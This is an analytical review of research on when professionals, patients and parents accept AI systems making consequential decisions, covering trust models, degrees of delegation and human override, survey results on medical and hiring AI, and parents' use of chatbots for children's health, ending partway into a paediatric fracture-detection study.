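# Trust in AI systems among professionals and parents: what makes people willing to hand over consequential decisions

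## What it means to hand a decision to an AI system

Researchers who study trust in AI systems examine the conditions under which people let a computer system make or shape a decision that matters to them, such as whether to continue a patient's medicine or which job applicants to interview. They draw on psychology, law and human factors, the branch of engineering that studies how people work with machines. The older literature covers autopilots and factory controllers, while newer work covers AI systems that read records, hold a conversation and reach a conclusion about a particular person.

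In January 2026 Utah announced that software from the company Doctronic would handle prescription renewals for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce described this as the first state-approved programme in the country in which an AI system can legally take part in such decisions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy limits the software to 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of medicines that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, and does not allow it to start or change a treatment (*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*).

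Now take an invented case. A nine-year-old boy with asthma uses an inhaler every day, and it is nearly empty. His mother opens an app and asks for another. Someone or something has to decide whether he should get the same medicine at the same dose. (Utah's list of eligible drugs does include asthma medicines, according to Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefit company.)

This decision is usually close to clerical. But suppose the boy spent a night in hospital three weeks ago and a specialist there changed his treatment. A dispensing record, which lists what pharmacies have handed out, could still show the old prescription as active, while his full health record would contain the discharge summary. A system relying on the dispensing record can therefore apply its rules perfectly and still renew the wrong inhaler. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026),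 draws the same contrast between a fill record and a clinical narrative, and adds that the missing history matters most in long-term illness.

### Trust, reliance and delegation

Researchers mostly separate trust, which is an attitude, from the act of using a system, though in everyday speech the mother "trusts" the app if she uses it. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as being willing "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party" because one expects them to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Under this definition, trust in an AI system is a person's willingness to be exposed to harm from its errors because they expect it to do well. The person takes on that risk only when they act on the trust.

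Mayer and colleagues also proposed that a person compares their trust in the other party with the risk they see in the situation, and goes ahead if the trust is greater. The mother might let an app renew a hay fever tablet but refuse to let it handle the inhaler, with no change in her opinion of the app. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of distrust, and so is consent as evidence of trust, because people also cooperate when they have no alternative or believe an outside control will catch a failure.

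In this model, trust depends partly on a person's general readiness to trust and partly on three judgements about the other party: its ability in the matter at hand, its benevolence (whether it wishes the person well) and its integrity (whether it keeps to principles the person accepts). Ability in one task does not carry over to another, so Mayer and colleagues insist that anyone asking "Do you trust them?" should specify what they are being trusted to do.

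It is not obvious that any of this applies to software. Mayer and colleagues wrote about people in organisations, and restricted their definition to a party whom the truster sees as acting with a will of its own. They say a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, argue that trust can extend to machines because people respond to technology socially. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They also rework the three judgements. Ability becomes performance, meaning what the system does and how reliably; integrity becomes process, meaning how it works and whether that suits the situation; and benevolence becomes purpose, meaning why its designers built it. It is still unclear whom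 the mother trusts, since her answer to a survey question could reflect trust in the software or in the company, the clinic or the state officials behind it.

Relying on a system means acting on its output, whatever one thinks of it. Lee and See distinguish this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, time and self-confidence. A doctor with sixty requests in her queue may rely on a system she thinks is mediocre. Another doctor may think well of the system but ignore it because opening it takes longer than making the decision himself.

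Delegating a decision to an AI system means letting its output settle the matter unless someone steps in. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use a broader definition that includes a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. The narrower definition is easier to apply to evidence, because an observer can see whether an output took effect without a human decision, while it may take a court to settle who is accountable for it.

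Lee and See's central idea is that trust should be calibrated, meaning that it should match what the system can do. People who trust a system beyond its capability are likely to over-rely on it and accept outputs that are wrong. Researchers call this automation bias when it happens because people check less. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system failed and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. When people trust a system too little, they reject help that would have served them. One form of this is algorithm aversion, in which people avoid an algorithm that performs better than the human alternative, especially after seeing it make a mistake.

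Lee and See also distinguish resolution, or how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability, from specificity, or whether that trust is tied to particular functions and times. A pharmacist with well-calibrated trust might let the software check refill dates all year but still read every request for a child who has just left hospital. An average score for "trust in AI" would not show this difference.

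### Four degrees of handing over

Engineers have devised scales of automation with as many as ten steps. Four are enough here, and the quickest way to tell them apart is by what happens if no person acts after the mother sends her request.

| Degree | The boy's inhaler | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| The AI informs | The system displays past refills and the hospital stay | No renewal |
| The AI recommends and a person decides | The system proposes a 60-day renewal; a doctor signs or refuses | No renewal |
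| The AI decides unless a person overrules it | The system sends the renewal to the pharmacy; a doctor or pharmacist can stop it | The boy gets the inhaler |
| The AI decides alone | The system sends the renewal and nobody can stop it in time | The boy gets the inhaler |

Delegation, in the sense above, begins at the third row, where a person's silence starts to count as approval. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a text on medical devices from a professional body for regulatory affairs, similarly distinguishes devices that wait for their user, devices that act while a user supervises and can intervene, and devices that act too fast for a user to intervene in time. A doctor who learns of the renewal the next morning likewise has authority over it but is too late to stop it.

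An override replaces the system's decision with a person's own. An adjustment changes the output before it takes effect, often within a set limit, such as cutting a 90-day renewal to 30 days so that someone sees the boy sooner. In human review, a person checks the output before it becomes final. Utah's programme uses human review in the first of its three phases, when a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. This places the software at the second degree.

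A single system can also have different degrees of control over different parts of a decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a designer can automate to different extents: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The boy's app might collect his refill history without supervision but only recommend what to do. His doctor would then make the final decision but have no say in which records she saw. If those records left out the discharge summary, her approval would add little.

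For a similar reason, the official degree of delegation can differ from the actual one. The Utah office notes in its memorandum that in ordinary American primary care, a covering clinician often approves refill requests from a queue with limited review of each patient, though precise national data are scarce. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, whose evidence appears on openparliament.ca, used the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which someone looks at an automated decision for three to five seconds and it then passes as a human one. The automated output is officially a recommendation, but in practice it is much closer to a decision that stands unless someone objects. The fair comparison for the boy's app is therefore the hurried renewal he would otherwise have got, not a long consultation with a doctor who knows him.

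### Inspecting, intervening and correcting

Designers and regulators offer three features besides competence as reasons to accept an AI decision. Inspectability means a person can find out how or why the system reached its output. Ability to intervene means a person can stop or overrule the system before its output takes effect. Correctability means someone can change a wrong decision afterwards and repair its effects, including at the request of the person affected. Each of these can exist without the others, though people often group them as "transparency and control".

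Suppose that on a Friday night the system refuses the renewal, explaining that the request came two weeks early and that this may signal worsening asthma. This system offers only inspectability. The mother can read every step of its reasoning, but nobody is on duty who could overrule the refusal, and if the boy has an attack on Sunday, reversing the decision on Monday will not undo it.

Or suppose the pharmacist can block any renewal, but the screen shows no reasons. She can intervene on a hunch or on what she remembers of the family. If she lets a harmful renewal through, no one can undo the doses the boy has already inhaled.

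Decisions that can only be corrected afterwards are less striking and probably more common. For example, an opaque system sends a 30-day supply of an inhaler when the doctor intended 90 days. Nobody could see why or stop it in time, but the mother phones the clinic, which issues the rest before the first inhaler runs out.

These cases also show that whether a mistake can be corrected depends on the harm as much as on the system. Tomašev and colleagues treat reversibility as a property of the task. For example, a person can discard a drafted email but cannot recall a sent one. They also treat verifiability, the ease of checking an outcome, as a property of the task, and argue that highly verifiable tasks need little trust. An inhaler renewal is easy to cancel, but the harm it causes a child is sometimes irreversible. The renewal is also hard to verify, since a child who stays well might have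 stayed well on a different dose.

The two trust models imply that these features affect people's willingness to rely on an AI system in different ways. Inspectability gives people information about the system's process, which can raise or lower their trust depending on what they find. The ability to intervene and correctability don't improve the system itself, but they reduce what the person stands to lose. On Mayer and colleagues' account, someone who accepts an AI system only because a doctor can stop it may be showing very little trust in the AI. They add that strong controls can keep trust from growing, because observers credit good behaviour to the controls. If the mother sees only renewals that a doctor has signed, she has little basis for judging the software by itself.

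### Whose acceptance

Four people might have to accept such a system, and they do not face the same choice.

The professional, here the doctor or pharmacist, uses the system as part of a job. She sees many cases, so she has some chance of learning where it fails, and she usually has the best access to the controls. Healthesystems reports that the programme in Utah identifies every AI-generated renewal to the pharmacist, who can pass any of them to a physician. But the professional's employer may have chosen the software, and her professional standing is at risk alongside the patient's health.

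The boy is the person the decision is about. In other settings, that person is a job applicant or a worker whose shifts an algorithm assigns. This person bears most of the harm, often sees a single decision but not the pattern, and may not know that an AI system was involved.

A parent decides for someone else, which strains the definition of trust. Mayer and colleagues had in mind a person who makes themselves vulnerable, but the mother mostly makes her son vulnerable. She may hold a system to a stricter standard for him than she would for herself, or to a looser one if the alternative is a weekend without medicine. Whether parents tend to be stricter or looser is an empirical question that a study of adults choosing for themselves cannot settle.

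Ordinary users may also hand over a decision when they ask a chatbot for advice. The mother, for example, might skip the renewal service and ask a general-purpose assistant whether an expired inhaler will do until Monday. This is formally the mildest degree of handing over, since the system only informs or recommends and she can ignore it. But no clinician or pharmacist checks the answer before she acts on it, so she has to judge it herself, even though she asked because she did not know.

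### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys can reach thousands of people and record what they say they would accept. Mayer and colleagues thought that measuring trust itself required a survey or something like it, because willingness cannot be observed from outside. They also insisted that researchers measure risk-taking through actual behaviour. Someone answering a survey question about a hypothetical inhaler risks nothing and may be picturing almost any system. Interviews reveal what people have in mind and why, including reasons that a questionnaire might not list, but they involve too few people to estimate how common a view is.

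In a judgement experiment, participants read about a decision and rate it, while the researcher varies one detail, such as whether a doctor could have overruled the AI. Random assignment lets the researcher attribute a difference in ratings to that detail, but the participants are still judging a story. In paid laboratory tasks, people make real choices and earn more if they rely on the algorithm when it is right and depart from it when it is wrong. These tasks have a known correct answer, but they are usually unfamiliar to participants and involve small sums. Studies of professionals give trained people realistic cases, though the samples are small and participants know that a researcher is watching.

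Records of deployed systems contain decisions with real consequences, but they are harder to interpret than they look. A log can show that a doctor accepted a recommendation, but not whether she agreed with it, trusted it or was tired. *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) counts people's exchanges with an AI assistant inside a web application and calls the count a proxy for reliance, not a measure of trust. The people in a log have often selected themselves, a problem the Utah office acknowledges in its own pilot. It also matters who keeps the record. The pilot's first published data came from Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, though the state has begun an independent review.

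Court cases and investigations reconstruct single failures in more detail than any experiment, including who could have stepped in and did not. They are weak evidence of how often failures happen, because decisions that cause no problems leave no case file. Statutes establish what a person may demand, such as an explanation or a human decision-maker. Finding out how many people make these demands, and whether doing so changes their outcome, requires the other kinds of evidence.

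## What patients, workers and professionals say they would accept

People who are asked in a survey about "AI in healthcare" have to imagine who makes the final decision. Two American surveys from 2026 did better by describing similar decisions more than once and varying the human's role.

The West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America, a joint initiative of the polling company Gallup and the health-policy organisation West Health, surveyed 5,330 adults. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reports that 56% were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions as long as their doctor could change or override them. Only 9% wanted AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review. The survey also asked about two specific tasks, reviewing images such as X-rays and making medication decisions based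 on a patient's history.

| Who decides | Comfortable: images | Comfortable: medication |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor, with some help from AI | 52% | 45% |
| AI, and a doctor can override it | 53% | 49% |
| AI, with no doctor involved | 13% | 11% |

People are about as willing to let an AI decide, subject to a doctor's override, as they are to let a doctor decide with the AI's help, although only the first is delegation. For medication, acceptance of delegation is four points higher, which is more than the survey's 1.7-point margin of error. Removing the doctor altogether lowers acceptance by about 40 points. People seem to care little about who makes the decision in the first place and a great deal about whether a doctor can stop it. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, that looks more like trust in doctors than trust in AI.

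Respondents may also have assumed that a doctor who *can* override a decision will review it. Press accounts of the poll differ on this. Thompson describes a doctor who can change or override the AI's decisions, while Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, describes a clinician who can "review and override" them. A doctor who reads every file is a much stronger safeguard than one who can override the AI but has sixty other requests waiting, and the 56% probably includes some people who pictured the first doctor and some who pictured the second.

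### Eight tasks, from translation to insurance claims

For *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026. They belong to a standing panel that Pasquini (2026), in *Methodology*, describes as nationally representative and randomly selected. For each of eight tasks, they could accept AI on its own, accept it with a final human review, or reject it. The second option describes a review that always happens.

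| Task | Reject any AI role | Accept AI with a final human review | Accept AI on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation for patients | 12% | 52% | 26% |
| Booking appointments | 18% | 44% | 29% |
| Ordering refills of a prescription | 21% | 53% | 17% |
| Note-taking during appointments | 23% | 56% | 13% |
| Analysis of medical scans | 26% | 60% | 6% |
| Explanation of lab results | 31% | 53% | 8% |
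| Diagnosis | 41% | 47% | 3% |
| Decisions on insurance claims | 46% | 38% | 5% |

For refills, 70% would accept AI with a human check, and for a diagnosis, 50% would. These figures include people who would let AI do the task alone, since they would presumably accept a check too.

The 41% in the diagnosis row are people who reject AI in any role. CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* describes them as the share who don't want AI making a diagnosis "on its own", but that share is 88%, because it also includes the 47% who insist on a review.

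The refill row is the closest match in either survey to the boy's inhaler, and 17% is fairly high for AI acting alone. But "ordering" a refill could mean sending a form to the pharmacy or deciding whether the patient should stay on the drug, and only the decision carries much risk for the boy. The West Health-Gallup medication question is clearly about the clinical decision, and 11% were comfortable with no doctor involved.

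Pew concludes that openness depends on what is at stake. This fits most of the table but does not explain the bottom row well. A wrong diagnosis can kill someone, while a patient can usually appeal against a refused claim, so people who worried mainly about irreversible harm should have put diagnosis last. They may instead be thinking about whose interests the system serves, which Lee and See called purpose. A patient who suspects that an insurer wants to pay less has reason to fear an accurate system as much as a faulty one. Pew did not ask people for their reasons, so this is a guess, but legislators seem to share the worry. Eight states enacted laws in 2026 that limit health insurers' ability to rely solely on automated systems to deny or reduce coverage, according to *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) from KFF, a health-policy research organisation.

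### How the wording moves the answer

Pew also asked the same people how they would feel if their own doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments. Thirty percent said they would be comfortable, 60% said they would be uncomfortable and 10% said they were not sure.

Under a third of Pew's respondents were comfortable with their doctor using AI at all, which is strange next to the other results. Half of the same sample would accept AI making a diagnosis if a human reviewed it. A doctor who uses AI still makes the decision, so this gives AI less authority than the arrangement that 56% of West Health-Gallup's respondents accepted, where AI decides and the doctor can overrule it. Yet it has only a little over half as much support.

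The safeguard probably explains some of this difference. The questions that got around 50% said that a human could review or overrule the AI. Pew's question about "your doctor" did not, so people may have pictured a doctor who reads out whatever the screen shows. People also compare the options they are given, so AI with a human check seems moderate next to AI alone but drastic next to an ordinary appointment. It is also easier to be "open to" something than to be comfortable with it. Neither organisation randomly assigned people to different wordings, so nobody can say how much each factor contributes.

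A figure for how many people "accept AI" therefore means very little without the question they were asked. Comparing answers to parallel questions is more reliable. In both surveys, acceptance drops steeply when no human is involved, whether the alternative is a human who reviews each case or one who can only intervene.

Comfort with AI also differs widely between groups. In Pew Research Center's *Adults with more education and higher incomes are slightly more comfortable*, 43% of upper-income adults are comfortable with their own doctor using AI, compared with 22% of lower-income adults, and 36% of men are comfortable with it, compared with 24% of women. Adults under 30 are the least comfortable age group, at 23%, while adults 65 and over are among the most comfortable, at 34%. The share of young adults who expect AI to make patients' health worse rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026.

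### Would a more accurate system change their minds?

People may refuse medical AI for reasons other than doubts about its ability, so better systems may not win them over. In Pew's survey, slightly more Americans expect AI to improve the accuracy of diagnoses (29%) than to worsen it (24%), and many don't know. They are much more pessimistic about its effects on the relationship between patient and doctor, which 47% expect it to damage and 10% expect it to help, and on the security of patients' information, which 51% expect to get worse and 8% expect to get better.

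A survey of hospital patients tests the point more directly, because one question assumed that AI and physicians were equally accurate. For *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries during 2023. Asked who should make a diagnosis in that case, nearly three-quarters (72.9%) wanted the two to work together with the physician making the final decision, and another 13.6% wanted them to have equal authority. Only 6.9% would give the AI the final word or let it diagnose alone, close to the 9% in the West Health-Gallup survey.

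Only 6.6% wanted physicians to diagnose without AI, whereas 41% in Pew's survey wanted no AI in diagnosis. The samples differ too much for a clean comparison, but the contrast suggests that telling people the AI is as good as a doctor makes them willing to have it involved, though not to let it decide.

Busch and colleagues also asked patients to choose between a highly accurate AI whose path to a decision was clearly comprehensible and a more accurate one whose path was not. Seven in ten (70.2%) chose the comprehensible one. This is the clearest survey evidence that patients value inspectability for its own sake, but the question didn't specify how much accuracy they would give up. Someone might accept one extra missed tumour in ten thousand in exchange for an explanation, but not one in fifty.

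The results also call for caution because Busch and colleagues recruited whoever was in the waiting room and willing to fill in a form, mostly in radiology departments. About 72% said they knew little about AI or had never heard of it, and they answered in 2023, so their answers reflect ideas about medical AI more than experience with it. Attitudes varied with patients' sociodemographic characteristics, and the hospital accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the answers. The share preferring the comprehensible system ranged from 62.8% in Asia to about 80% in North and South America.

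*Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analyses data from 30,994 people in 35 countries on their willingness to let AI act as a companion, mental-health adviser, teacher to children or doctor. People were most willing to accept AI as a companion and least willing to accept it as a doctor. Women were less willing than men to accept it in every role, especially in medicine and education. Willingness still differed between countries by nearly 30 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for individual attitudes and feelings.

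Trust in online information was the strongest predictor of willingness for all four roles. Optimism and life satisfaction mattered less, and loneliness was only weakly linked even to wanting an AI companion. Trust in online information resembles the general readiness to trust in Mayer and colleagues' model. If it drives much of people's willingness, explanations and override buttons can have only a limited effect. But each person was surveyed only once, so willingness may instead increase trust in online information, or both may reflect something else, such as good experiences with technology.

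The ranking of roles is also less certain than the 35-country data suggest. In those data, an AI mental-health adviser is more acceptable than an AI doctor. But in Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare*, a May 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, most said they would trust only a human healthcare provider for emotional support, and most said the same about adjusting medicines.

### Hiring, loans and parole

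Outside medicine, the person who can overrule the AI often doesn't represent the interests of the person affected by the decision. A doctor owes her patient a duty of care, but a manager who reviews an AI's shortlist works for the employer.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 American adults, conducted in July and early August 2026, about five decisions: whom to hire, who gets a loan, who gets into college, who gets parole and who goes first for a medical procedure. For each decision, fewer than one in ten would let AI decide unsupervised, and between 45% and 54% said it should have no part. About a third (34%) would let it assist with hiring without making the final decision, and 26% would let it assist with parole.

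Opposition to AI is about as strong in these decisions as in insurance claims, and stronger than in diagnosis. In all the unpopular decisions, including the medical decision of who gets a procedure first, one person gets something and another doesn't. So the public may be distinguishing between finding out what is true about a person and deciding what that person deserves, rather than between medicine and everything else. This pattern still needs testing, because the Rutgers and Pew surveys used different questions and different kinds of sample (Rutgers recruited online volunteers to fill quotas, then reweighted them).

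One weakness of these numbers as evidence about employment is that they come from the general public. An applicant who has sent off eighty forms and heard nothing may compare the AI with a recruiter who never opened her CV, while a survey respondent is more likely to compare it with a fair-minded person who read the whole application. Rutgers also reports on only one employment decision, hiring. Employers can't assume that people would accept AI on the same terms for setting pay or choosing whom to dismiss, since losing a job or wages is a bigger loss than not being hired.

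Workers also have less freedom than patients to act on their opinions. Among employed adults, 44% use AI for work, and 31% say their job requires it. When a job requires people to use AI, their use is little evidence that they trust it.

### Being told, and having a say

People want to know when an AI system is involved, even in cases where they don't much mind its use. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) draws on the same June Pew survey, in which 72% think it extremely or very important for a provider to tell them about AI use. 81% want to know if AI helps make a diagnosis, 64% if it orders refills and 56% if it schedules an appointment. The demand is just as broad at work. In the Rutgers survey, 76% say employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, and fewer than 6% disagree.

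Disclosure is much weaker than inspectability. The boy's mother could learn that software renewed the inhaler and still not know that it did so without the discharge summary. Disclosure matters mostly because other rights depend on it, since a person who doesn't know that an AI system made a decision has no reason to ask how it did so or to demand a human review.

Many patients can't tell whether AI has been used in their care. Yam and colleagues found that 16% of Americans say a provider has used it, 37% say none has and 46% don't know. Of those who say one has, only 22% think they understand very or extremely well how it was used. In West Health-Gallup's separate survey of providers, 89% of clinicians had used AI for work in the past year. Many of those uses, such as looking up a drug, would not count as AI in a particular patient's care, but the gap between 16% and 89% is very wide.

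In Pew's survey, 53% of respondents also feel they have little or no say over whether their provider uses AI, and 63% would like more. Declining AI beforehand differs from the three features designers usually offer, because the patient decides before there is any output to inspect, stop or correct. None of these surveys shows how many people would actually decline if a receptionist offered them the choice, or whether they would still decline if it meant, for example, waiting another two weeks.

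### What doctors ask for

Clinicians seem to underestimate how many patients would accept AI that a doctor can override. In a West Health-Gallup survey of 1,007 clinicians, 36% thought most of their patients would be comfortable with this. Thompson compares this with the 56% of patients who said they were comfortable and calls the difference a 20-point gap.

Subtracting the 36% from the 56% doesn't really make sense, because the first is the share of clinicians who thought most patients were comfortable and the second is the share of patients who were. A doctor who believed that 48% of her patients were comfortable would not say that "most" were, though her estimate would be only eight points too low. If every doctor thought the same, the "gap" would be 56 points. The survey does support a weaker claim, that most clinicians don't expect a majority of patients to be comfortable, when a modest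 majority are. The 36% also doesn't measure how comfortable the clinicians are themselves, so it can't support a headline saying that patients are more comfortable than doctors.

Physicians' conditions for accepting AI concern things that patients seldom see. In a survey summarised in Healthcare News' *News & Notes*, 88% said robust validation of safety and efficacy was critical for wider adoption, and 86% said the same of data privacy. Most (85%) want employers to consult or involve them in decisions about adopting AI. A clear liability framework ranked first among the regulatory steps that might build their trust.

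It makes sense that doctors rank liability so highly. Patients are reassured by a doctor who can overrule the AI, but the doctor takes on an extra duty and may have to answer for any AI decision she does not overrule. KFF reports that the leaders of the Federation of State Medical Boards have argued for keeping physicians accountable for their use of AI. The American Medical Association, the largest American doctors' organisation, has not settled the matter. According to KFF, its October 2026 framework for AI systems that take on clinical functions sets out questions about evidence, oversight and accountability but imposes no requirements.

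Doctors also worry that they will become worse at overruling AI. In the Healthcare News summary, 88% are concerned about losing skills, particularly physicians with under ten years in practice. Only 20% of the clinicians in the West Health-Gallup survey had received any formal training in AI. If these worries are justified, doctors' ability to overrule AI, the safeguard the public relies on most, will weaken as they use it more.

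Doctors want a more practical kind of transparency than most policy documents describe. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that 72% of doctors and 59% of nurses want to see citations and sources within their workflow, while about half of clinicians want the AI to show detailed reasoning. Wolters Kluwer sells clinical reference products, so it has an interest in this result. The preference is still plausible, because a doctor can check a cited guideline in a minute, while a fluent chain of reasoning may take longer to check and provide weaker evidence.

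### What people do in the meantime

Almost everyone in these surveys wants a professional to have the last word, yet many of them consult AI without one. In January 2026, SSRS polled 1,007 adults for Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026). Only 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024, but the medical centre reports that 51% of adults surveyed had relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a medical professional.

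The 51% can hardly be a share of all adults, because fewer people than that seem to use AI for health at all. Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* puts the share who have used it for health information or advice at 25%, based on a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. This may be low, since 2,407 people answered the question behind West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) counted 1,306 people who use chatbots for health or medical reasons, about 37% of its sample before weighting. Verasight's figure for the previous three months was 44%. The share who used AI to make an important health decision without involving a professional must be smaller than any of these.

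The 51% probably refers to people who use AI for health. *Public comfort with AI in health care falls, Ohio State survey finds*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives the poll's other figures as shares of those users, such as the 62% who used AI to understand symptoms before deciding whether to seek care, although it repeats the 51% as a share of adults. If about half of users have made such a decision, and users are between 25% and 44% of the population, then roughly 13% to 23% of adults have done so, which is still tens of millions of people. On this reading, the 42% and the 51% describe different groups, so the poll doesn't show that most adults reject AI and yet follow its advice.

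The surveys also cover different acts. Someone who is "open to AI as part of their care" agrees to let a hospital use it on them, while someone who asks a chatbot about a rash chose the tool, can ignore the answer and can stop at any time. A person could consistently want AI under their own control and refuse it under somebody else's. It is still hard to explain why the chatbot users act on AI advice without a professional's involvement, a safeguard that respondents in every other survey say they want.

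Few people who use AI for health information seem to do so out of trust. Among those who had used it in the past 30 days, Raynes and Maese's Gallup survey found that a third trusted it, including 4% who trusted it strongly, a third distrusted it and the rest did neither. Still, 14% had skipped a visit to a provider because of what the AI told them. Digital Health Insights reports similar results from Pew, in which 48% of users find the tools convenient and 18% think the information is highly accurate. Most use AI alongside medical care, with 59% of recent users in the Gallup survey researching on their own before they see a doctor.

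Some of the people with the greatest misgivings about AI use it because they cannot afford the doctor they would prefer. Among recent users in households earning under $24,000 a year, 32% said they had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. In Pew's survey, lower-income adults were about half as likely as upper-income adults to be comfortable with AI in their care.

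## How parents decide whether to rely on AI for a child

When a parent relies on an AI system for a child, the parent is responsible for the decision and the child suffers if it is wrong. Unlike an adult who follows bad advice about her own rash and will usually notice if it spreads, a toddler did not choose the risk and may not be able to say what hurts, so the parent also has to watch for signs that the decision was wrong. These parents can choose whether to rely on AI, unlike families whom child-welfare agencies investigate with an algorithm's help or whom Dutch tax officials wrongly accused of childcare-benefit fraud.

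Researchers have rarely tested whether people are stricter about AI when deciding for a child than when deciding for themselves. In *Exploring the Acceptance and Opportunities of Using a Specific Generative AI Chatbot*, a study of families of children with rheumatological conditions, parents were equally likely to use a chatbot for their own health and for their child's. That result only covers looking up information, so parents could still be stricter about treatment.

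### Reminders, alerts and serious choices

For *Between Hope and Skepticism*, Shamsi, Namnabati and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 parents of chronically ill children and 15 healthcare providers in three rural districts of Isfahan province, Iran. The face-to-face interviews took place between March and August 2024 and averaged 52 minutes. Six of the children had type 1 diabetes, five had asthma and the rest had conditions such as epilepsy and congenital heart disease. Ten of the providers were community health workers, who handle everyday care in Iranian villages and refer harder cases to the cities.

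The parents wanted AI to help with many things, but not to make the important decisions. One mother hoped for an app that would warn her before her child's breathing got worse and spare her some long trips to the city hospital. Another wanted a chatbot to guide her step by step until she reached the clinic when her child suddenly struggled to breathe. A mother who would let AI remind her of medicines or alert her to symptoms added that "when it comes to serious choices, I need a real doctor".

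Shamsi and colleagues take this to mean that parents want a clinician to interpret the child's situation and accept responsibility for the decision. But the parents they quote mostly say they want a doctor because a doctor can see the child, understand what is unusual about him and listen to the family's fears. If these parents mean what they say, it would not be enough for a doctor to take responsibility by approving a recommendation from a queue of sixty without doing any of that.

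It is also unclear who would provide the oversight. Parents in these villages are interested in AI partly because specialists are hours away, and one mother described selling produce or borrowing money to pay for each trip. Local clinics are also short of staff, and a nurse worried that her colleagues would have to monitor the tools constantly and "explain every AI decision to worried families". The oversight parents ask for would therefore take up health workers' time, and the shortage of that time is part of why AI appeals to parents.

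One mother had been afraid of new apps because she might press the wrong button and hurt her child. After a health worker showed her how to use one, she felt that the technology had become a friend. The lesson relieved her fear of causing harm herself, but it didn't cover whether the app's advice was any good. This kind of trust comes from the health worker, and it would probably have grown just as much if the app had been unreliable.

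Few of the parents describe having used AI, so these interviews are mainly about what people expect from it. The paper also labels a father P-12 in one place and a mother P-12 in another, so it is hard to tell how many parents it quotes.

### Parents who already ask a chatbot

In *Is it a Reliable Guide*, Erol and Erol (2026) collected written answers from 30 parents in Türkiye between February and April 2026. Every parent had a child aged three or under and had already used a tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini for something to do with that child. Fourteen used one daily. The researchers recruited through their own networks and asked people to pass the invitation on, which produced a well-educated group, with 25 of the 30 holding at least a university degree. Because the parents typed their answers into an online form, the researchers could not ask them to clarify.

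Parents asked AI about fever, vomiting, stool colour, vaccination schedules and whether a child's height was normal for his age. They also asked what to cook, which toys to buy and how to explain death. They applied the answers directly, filtered them by what they knew of their own child, or used them to prepare for seeing a professional. One parent wrote that even if AI gave very good answers, "I would definitely ask a human".

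Erol and Erol report that filtering was more common than direct application, but their summary table doesn't support this. It lists four parents under direct application and three under each of the other practices. The table may give only examples, but that leaves 20 of the 30 parents unaccounted for and the relative sizes of the groups unknown.

They also suggest that parents apply advice directly when it seems clear, practical and low in risk. That is plausible, but one of the four parents who usually try to do what the AI recommends also reported asking it what to do when the child gets sick. Some parents use AI even though they distrust it. One who found it a source of anxiety and "very easy to misuse" had used it to draw up a feeding schedule with probiotics for a sick two-year-old. Another, who thought it unsafe, had asked it about the colour of a stool. Many of the American adults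 who consulted AI about their health didn't trust it either.

The parents seem to get reassurance from AI as well as information. Several said they felt less anxious, and one described a sense of control when nobody else was around to tell her whether she was doing something wrong. Another said that grandparents used to pass on their experience, but parents in small families now have to work things out alone. That parent's family used to take the children to the doctor "for the smallest things" and now asks AI instead, which saves time and money. Erol and Erol nevertheless conclude that AI supports parents and does not replace human judgement or expert help.

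### A children's emergency department at night

Deffaa, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*, asked families about AI in a hospital that was using it. Between April and September 2025, they enrolled 667 children and teenagers who came to Leipzig's university hospital outside normal hours with a suspected fracture. A junior doctor with three months to four years of experience read each X-ray and decided on treatment. Every second day, the doctor also saw the output of a commercial AI system, which classified the image as showing a definite fracture, a possible fracture or no fracture. The next day, at least two paediatric radiologists reread every image, and the hospital called back any child whose diagnosis needed correcting.

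| Outcome | Without AI (405 examinations) | With AI (262 examinations) |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists revised the diagnosis | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| The revision changed treatment | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| The junior doctor consulted a senior | 14.3% | 12.5% |
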